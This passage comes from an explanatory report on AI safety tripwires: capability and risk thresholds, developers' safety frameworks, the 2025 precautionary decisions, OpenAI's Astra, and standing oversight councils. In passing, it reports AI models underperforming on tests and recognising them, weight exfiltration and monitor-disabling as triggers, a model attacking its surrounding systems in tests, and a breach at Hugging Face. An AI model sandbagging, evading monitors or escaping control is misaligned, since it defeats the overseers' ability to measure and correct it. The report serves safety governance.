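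Bova and colleagues then suppose that there are no good tests above level 6. The weaker regime now misses the crossing 40 per cent of the time. If the threshold itself is above level 6, even the stronger regime has a more than 80 per cent chance of missing it. The numbers are purely illustrative, but the reason for the pattern is general. If tests at the threshold miss a model that has reached it, tests slightly above the threshold give the developer another chance to catch it. Concentrating every test on extreme danger is also a mistake, because the developer then loses track of how close its models are to that level. Bova and colleagues advise dividing the effort between tests near the current level and tests well beyond it.

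*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that harm depends on a model's capabilities and also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. The paper compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation guidance requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

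A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a developer does not spend money guarding against an impressive but harmless ability. It can measure cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps the developer divide its safety budget sensibly. It also leaves engineers free to choose the cheapest safeguard that works. Companies that consider whether a capability could cause a disaster, but not how likely that is, may set thresholds that are too strict.

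The drawback is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well, because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. A risk model links the acceptable risk to the capability thresholds by tracing the steps from an ability to a harm. To use invented figures, a company that would tolerate an added 1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and expects 20 serious attempts a year, could let its AI model raise the success rate of each attempt by about 0.05 percentage points. It would set the capability threshold at the point where it thinks the AI model starts to give that much help. This approach is sensible,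 but the threshold is still uncertain because it depends on uncertain risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues want those estimates to inform the choice of threshold but not to determine it.

They give computing power a smaller role. It is easy to measure early but is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to select models that need closer examination.

A trigger can also depend on what a model does, such as disabling a monitor or trying to copy its own weights to an outside server. This detects a tendency to misbehave, which a test of ability does not measure. It comes later than a capability trigger because someone must first see the model misbehave, but during training or internal use that may still be before any harm. OpenAI's pause over its long-task model began this way, with failures that its existing tests had not covered. It is hard to decide which behaviour is serious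 enough to be a trigger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* gives the example of a model that escapes with its own weights but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. A condition such as "any unauthorised copying of weights" avoids that argument, but it means some halts will be over accidents.

Incidents in the outside world come later than any other signal, usually after the system has hurt someone. They reveal routes to harm that nobody imagined, and problems that appear only when millions of people use a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting systems because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every substantial harm. Incident triggers suit frequent, limited harms but are almost useless for an engineered pandemic, because the first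 incident might be the catastrophe.

Minor events can give an earlier signal than major ones. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, expresses flood frequency in terms of when several floods are likely to reach a set height within a set monitoring period. Planners can then respond to a run of modest floods without waiting for a severe one. An AI company could similarly count how many attempts each quarter get past its first filter but not its second. The count is informative only if small failures have the same causes as large ones.

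Outside events can change how dangerous a model is even when the model stays the same. Karnofsky notes that better controls on DNA synthesis could reduce the biological risk from a given capability. The danger could increase if thieves obtained the weights or another company released a tool that made the model more useful to attackers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that developers should add external triggers, including measures of harm to society. It also observes that the external condition in Anthropic's policy loosens requirements, since the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. The notice a company gets varies by event, as it may know about a new law a year ahead but learn of a theft months after it happened.

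These differences are a reason to use several kinds of trigger. A developer that relies only on capability tests has no plan for dangers the tests do not cover, and one that waits for incidents has no time to build safeguards.

### A worked example: whether a passed test is enough

Suppose a developer can add safeguards to a model for $50 million, and the safeguards will prevent a $10 billion loss if the model is dangerous. They are worth buying if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5 per cent, because the expected loss they prevent is then more than $50 million.

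Before any test, the developer puts the chance at 2 per cent. The expected loss is then $200 million, so the developer should buy the safeguards unless a test gives it good reason not to. The available tests can flag a safe model (a false alarm) or pass a dangerous one (a miss). Suppose 10 per cent of safe models set off a false alarm.

If 200 of 10,000 models are dangerous and 9,800 are safe, a test that wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models will flag 980 of them and pass 8,820. The test will miss 20 dangerous models if it catches 90 per cent of them, and 60 if it catches 70 per cent.

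| | Test that catches 90% | Test that catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after passing | 0.23% | 0.68% |
| Expected loss if it goes ahead without safeguards | $23 million | $68 million |

If a model passes the better test, its estimated risk falls below 0.5 per cent and the developer can go ahead without the safeguards. A pass on the weaker test does not lower the estimate that far, because a test has to catch about 78 per cent of dangerous models to do so. A developer that accepts passes from the weaker test will lose about $66 million per model on average, counting disasters and the safeguards it buys after a flag. It would lose less by skipping the test and always spending $50 million on safeguards.

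The result also depends on the size of the loss. At Karnofsky's higher figure of $100 billion, the break-even chance falls to 0.05 per cent, and a pass on either test is too weak to show that the risk is below that level.

False alarms are much less serious than misses in this example, but there are many more of them. The better test flags 1,160 models, of which 980 are safe. Acting on a flag is still clearly right, because a flagged model has a 15.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, but staff will see more than five false alarms for every real one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Bova and colleagues describe how this can happen under a deadline, when people dismiss an early warning as false and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. Reducing false alarms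 therefore has a benefit that the calculation leaves out, because it makes managers more likely to act on a real one.

### A worked example: how early the warning should come

Flood planners in New Zealand distinguish three points. A signal warns that a decision is approaching, a trigger starts the change of plan, and the change has to take effect before the water reaches a harmful level. An early-warning threshold for AI serves the same purpose, and its level depends on how long the developer needs to respond.

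Suppose that a capability doubles every 4 months, safeguards take 6 months to build, and the developer tests every 2 months. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning level just after a test. The developer finds out 2 months later and finishes the safeguards 6 months after that. In those 8 months the capability doubles twice, so the warning level must be a quarter of the dangerous level.

As a formula, with all times in months:

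warning level = dangerous level × 2^(−(building time + testing interval) ÷ doubling time)

Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold considerably. If the capability doubles every 3 months, the threshold drops to about 16 per cent. If the safeguards take 2 months longer than planned, it drops to about 18 per cent. Testing every month instead of every two raises it only to about 30 per cent, so shortening the building work usually gains more than testing more often. The 25 per cent threshold also leaves no margin, because the safeguards are ready just as the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy set its alarm a factor of six below the level of concern, which allowed for more than the fourfold growth assumed here, although it measured growth in effective compute.

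A very low threshold also has drawbacks. The developer will sometimes start building safeguards for a capability that then stops improving, and it has to use tests that can distinguish between models that are all still fairly weak.

The calculation works only if a quarter of a capability is a meaningful quantity. That may be true of the length of task a model can complete or the number of software flaws it finds in a week. It is much less clear what a quarter of the ability to advise a weapon-maker would be, so a developer would have to choose an intermediate task and argue that it lies about two doublings short of the dangerous level. The calculation also depends on smooth growth. Bova and colleagues consider a case in which danger follows an S-shaped curve as general ability rises, staying low for a long time and then climbing quickly. In that case, a threshold based on past doublings would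 give too little warning.

### What the sums leave out

The 2 per cent figure in the first example was invented. If the chance of danger before testing is above about 4.3 per cent, the safeguards are justified even after a pass on the better test. If it is below about 0.06 per cent, they are not justified even after a flag, so the test is not worth running. Between those levels, the developer should follow the test's result. In practice, informed people could easily disagree about which of the three cases applies. To estimate the chance of danger, Karnofsky suggests panels of forecasters, studies of what people can do with expert help, and comparisons with past disasters, though he expects that estimates of AI threats will never be as conclusive as anyone would like.

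Robust decision making lets a developer choose without settling the dispute. Always buying the safeguards costs $50 million whatever the true risk. Relying on the better test costs about $26 million on average if 2 per cent of models are dangerous, but about $109 million if 10 per cent are. A developer that cannot tell which percentage is right may reasonably pay the $50 million rather than risk the higher cost. Agreement between companies is harder to reach. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When players do not know where the disastrous threshold lies, their contributions collapse, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

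The first example also assumes that a dangerous model performs at its full ability in the test. One barrier to testing that Bova and colleagues list is that AI systems may have incentives to underperform, which would make tests least sensitive at the highest levels of danger. If a quarter of dangerous models always passed by underperforming, a test that catches 90 per cent of the others would catch only 67.5 per cent overall. The risk after a pass would rise from 0.23 to about 0.73 per cent, and the developer could no longer go ahead.

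Repeating the test does not necessarily solve this. If two weak tests each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, together they are as good as the better test, because only 9 per cent of dangerous models pass both. Using both also raises the false alarm rate from 10 to 19 per cent. But a model that hides its ability in one test will probably hide it in the other, so the developer gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as monitoring what the model does in ordinary work.

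People can also distort the measure. A team that knows the threshold can choose easier questions, put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, or, as Bova and colleagues note, report the risk only after applying safeguards that have only a short track record. Risk estimates are especially easy to distort because they depend so much on judgement. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates with a "veneer of plausibility". They suggest using outside assessors and dividing the question among them so that nobody can easily steer the total. For example, one person would estimate the added risk at the stage of acquiring a biological weapon, and another at the stage of releasing it. The company still chooses the assessors, however, unless a regulator does.

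The largest omission is whose money is at stake. In the example, the developer pays $50 million and society loses $10 billion. A company that expects to bear only $100 million of that loss, through lawsuits and lost business, would break even on the $50 million at a 50 per cent chance of danger, a hundred times the break-even level for society as a whole. This is a strong reason not to leave the choice to the company, even if its managers are honest and its tests are good.

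Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and better incentives. Regulators in other fields have based this decision on the risks people already accept in daily life, on limits used in other industries, or, less often, on weighing costs against benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges across industries and countries from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, for example, the acceptable likelihood falls by a factor of 100 when deaths rise by a factor of 10.

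Many industries set two risk levels. Risk above the higher level is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than the benefit they bring. An AI regulator could do the same, and require a company to notify it or get its permission when a risk estimate falls between the two levels. Bommasani and colleagues add that policymakers need a way to revise the thresholds they set, and to replace the measure itself if it stops tracking the danger.

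Karnofsky wants the public to have a say too, because which catastrophes justify costly safeguards is a question of values. Regulators would still have to check the companies' figures, and may need to make their own estimates. The necessary information is currently split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about likely attackers and society's weak points.

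## Tripwires in AI developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each rewritten their safety frameworks at least once since 2023. All three have trigger conditions for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. They differ over cyberattacks, manipulation and models that act against their developers' wishes, and even more over what the company must do once a model crosses a threshold.

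### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. A model crosses its lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the upper threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

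Another threshold depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety.

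The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, it would instead become 81 times as effective.

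The July revision dealt with the case in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without the tools, and they brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue. The company could therefore automate a large part of its research and still be below the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance the tests for whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its most accurate tests kept changing. It instead required an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. It also dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety margin, since nobody could predict abilities well enough to say how wide the margin should be. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its version notes that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish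 that margin.

The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers). For novel weapons, it will extend those protections to more uses of the model. The policy recommends that the industry go further for novel weapons, with security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

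For automated research, the plan includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. It also includes an internal method of finding jailbreaks that outperforms the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that a closely related goal for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers was completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

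Anthropic has to delay development or release only if its own model and its competitors meet certain conditions. Its model must have crossed the automated-research threshold or, in some cases, be about to cross it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must at least match their precautions before continuing. Neither rule applies when a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. These conditional promises replaced its earlier pledge to pause.

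Anthropic's policy contains at least one complete tripwire. When the company determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach, alongside a separate document for legal compliance. In August the company began rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

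OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had gained a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline.

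OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to release. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. It can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, before deciding whether the model has reached the threshold.

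A High model needs adequate security controls during development as well as safeguards before release. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Unlike Anthropic's competitor clauses, which can require a delay, OpenAI's clause can only relax a requirement.

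In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch found the second version clearer than the first, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally omit how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and said the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair for the High level, where OpenAI must judge whether it has "sufficiently" minimised a risk but has no stated probability to aim for. The instruction to halt is more definite, though OpenAI also judges when it ends, by deciding whether it has specified good enough safeguards.

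### Google DeepMind's levels, and how the three compare

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Many of its Critical Capability Levels refer directly to harm. A model reaches the cyber level, for instance, if its help with high-impact attacks adds to expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets early-warning thresholds below the critical levels and prepares a response when a model reaches one. Google DeepMind must review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. For the advanced critical levels in AI research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use.

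The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training to make and use a catastrophic weapon; or replaces scarce specialists in developing a novel one | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a person | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
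| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost; or progress doubles its pace, largely through automation | High: equals a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substantially accelerates AI progress; or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |
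| Misaligned models | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | No separate threshold; safeguards against misalignment apply at some other thresholds | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| How the company decides | Argument from several kinds of evidence | Automated tests, then deeper study if needed | Early-warning tests, then further assessment |
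| Main action | Keep or extend safeguards and publish risk analyses; delay in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High; halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Response plan at the warning; safety case before release at the critical level |

Anthropic's column has a gap for cyberattacks, even though cybersecurity is the area in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical. Anthropic addresses some risks outside this policy, so the gap does not mean that it ignores them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and handles it through rules for its products.

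The thresholds for automated research could also give different results for the same model. OpenAI's measure of progress requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024. Anthropic requires only a doubling, but measures it against the pace it would have expected, and also requires signs that progress will accelerate further. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

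### Triggers based on outcomes and behaviour

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, first described catastrophes Meta wanted to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic, and then the scenarios that could lead to them. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development. If a model gave significant help without making a scenario possible, Meta would hold back the release until it had reduced the risk.

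Because of the word "uniquely", a model would not meet the condition if a rival's model or an ordinary search engine already gave the same help, however dangerous that help is. This keeps a company from guarding information that anyone can find. But once several companies have released similar models, each can cite the others' models to argue that its own does not meet the condition.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, used numerical limits on behaviour. The company aimed to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and to have its models lie in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. These conditions are easy to check. The first one tests the safeguard, however, so a model could become much better at designing weapons without reaching the limit if it went on refusing. The second allows a great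 deal of lying.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies' policies. It grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

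The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent, which means that much of what the other industries do was missing from all twelve frameworks. Almost all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to look systematically for risks they had not thought of. The second failure matters for tripwires because a company that sets a threshold without a clear obligation to stop there postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to stop.

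The percentages depend on which criteria the researchers included and how they weighted them, and another reasonable list would give different totals. The study also graded only documents, so a company that takes precautions without writing them down would score badly, and one that makes detailed promises and breaks them could score well.

The frameworks have also changed since then. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite added regular risk reports, which would probably raise its score under the criteria, but left out specific tests and lists of controls, which would probably lower it. The finding about missing risk tolerances is likely to last longer than the ranking, because neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's framework gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

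### The first precautionary decisions, in 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included its pledge not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The company acted because it could no longer clearly rule out that its new model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

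Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Opus 4 system card, participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. The result showed substantial help with one step, though the trial was small and a written plan is far from a working weapon. Anthropic thought the result was too close to the level of concern to dismiss.

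Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow set of dangerous questions about weapons, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It had published plans for many of these measures in October 2024. Eight days before the activation, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to this kind of misuse than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is plausible for weapons advice to novices, but the timing of the change meant that the company had less to build before the release.

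In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, used classifiers to monitor it constantly and set up procedures for dealing with violations. The company had described its preparations in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the threshold (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

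In 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. The company thought that a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards. It went ahead with the release. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it had a positive test result, but for a threshold that it had deliberately set low. The alert gave it time to prepare and obliged it to do much less than the other two companies did.

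### Astra and the Critical cyber level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Tests over the preceding days had shown large improvements in coding and cybersecurity, and experts had also assessed the model. The company announced its conclusion the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, let other work on the model continue, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

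OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model, so it is unclear how much training OpenAI would have stopped if the threshold had been the only warning.

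OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for its more capable models. It estimated that this took about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

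By 1 September the company had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

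This is much stronger evidence than either company had in 2025, because the model did a large part of what the threshold describes. But the threshold refers to finding and exploiting flaws of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system would carry over to other targets. It stated that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

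OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so other filters would have to catch about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, though if it recognised the test, it might have behaved differently elsewhere.

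OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to expand access through a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI's monitors could also interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security.

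For almost four weeks, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical and stopped the parts of the work that it considered unsafe. By the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had already restarted the large training run, on 28 August, and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The instruction to halt development would have applied most plainly if OpenAI had publicly described Astra as Critical and the safeguards as inadequate at the same time, which it never did. OpenAI described the new safeguards in its posts, but had not yet made the update to the framework that it had expected to make first.

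OpenAI has since added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. On 18 November, OpenAI said it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Acting because nobody can rule the danger out

The frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do, but Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 and August 2026 acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. This is the cautious choice when tests are too weak to exclude danger, and it lets safeguards start earlier. OpenAI's new monitoring applies the same reasoning on a small scale. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

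Under this approach, a company that has switched on the safeguards has less reason to run an expensive trial to find out whether the model is really dangerous, so outsiders may never learn whether the threshold was in the right place. OpenAI did continue its investigation of Astra and reached a firm conclusion within a month. It helped that researchers can test attacks on software directly, which they cannot do with a pandemic.

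Precaution is also easier when the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had spent months preparing for ASL-3, so it could activate the safeguards and release Opus 4 on the same day. The threshold for automated research was harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic acted on this doubt without delaying the model, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model that was close to the written case that crossing the threshold would have required.

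Anthropic's later reports rely on long arguments instead of a single test. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several of the claims at once. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI announced its own slowdown within days.

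Anthropic may have reached another threshold since. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that the company had activated part of its policy by 19 November. The summary also includes criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, about a race towards AI that can build itself. The activated part may therefore be the automated-research threshold, though a second-hand summary is weak evidence for that. If it is, the promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors could now apply.

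OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared limits would add a more general trigger condition. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity can be measured for any language model without anyone having to imagine a particular weapon. But Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

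## What a standing council is for, and how one is designed

Before OpenAI could declare that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, people at the company had to judge whether the test results were strong enough. An organisation can leave such judgements to whoever is running the launch, or give them to a standing council with a defined remit.

Councils differ most in how much power they have over managers. An advisory council gives opinions that managers are free to ignore. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI. If consultation is compulsory, managers have to hear the council before they act but can still reject its advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the company's leaders can reject, comes close to this.

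A council with blocking power can prevent an action by withholding its consent. For instance, before changing a study, American medical researchers need approval from an institutional review board, which protects the participants. An oversight council leaves the decision to managers but can hold them accountable for it, and may be able to replace them, as a company's board of directors can.

A single officer, such as a chief risk officer, can decide faster than a council, and everyone knows who is accountable. But one person knows less than a well-chosen group and may be easier to overrule. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation has followed a policy or standard but does not set it. A crisis team contains an incident and then stands down, whereas a council keeps working between incidents.

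### Why a written trigger still needs a council

Medicine has long used triggers and councils together. Since the early 1960s, some clinical trials have had a monitoring board, a group of doctors and statisticians who compare how patients on each treatment are doing while the trial is running. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the American drug regulator, explains that the board recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor, often the company developing the drug, decides. The sponsor should not normally see the comparisons, because they could influence how it runs the trial. Many boards also have a stopping boundary, a strength of evidence set in advance at which they consider ending the trial early.

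An AI council must first commission the foresight work that produces trigger conditions. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future that discusses long-term possibilities with the government. The OECD reports that, in Finland's experience, foresight works best inside existing structures, and warns that a central organisation that controls it too tightly may become slow and lose touch with practical realities. A council at an AI developer would therefore do better to ask the security and research teams for scenarios than to write them all itself.

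The council can then choose the conditions, and sometimes it should decide not to set one. *Women's Health Initiative Strong and Healthy Pragmatic Physical Activity Intervention Trial* describes an American study of whether exercise prevents heart disease in older women. The study's monitoring board decided not to set a boundary for stopping the study if the programme looked useless, because exercise might help with other health problems. It also advised against a boundary for early success, since a definite answer would probably be worth more than an earlier, less clear one.

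Some dangers arise that no tripwire was written to detect. The board monitoring the Women's Health Initiative trials saw unexpected signs that hormones given after the menopause were harming the heart and blood vessels. It spent several years deliberating over what to recommend (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007, *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*). Without a board, the pattern might have gone unnoticed, but an AI developer that took years to respond to a warning would have released several more models in the meantime.

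A council also has to revise its list of conditions, preferably when it has no new result to judge. The FDA advises that monitoring boards should not redesign a trial after seeing comparative results. If outside evidence justifies a change, people who have not seen those results should propose it. Similarly, an AI company could have one group judge a model's tests and another revise the thresholds, or it could revise the thresholds only between models.

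### How a monitoring board uses a stopping boundary

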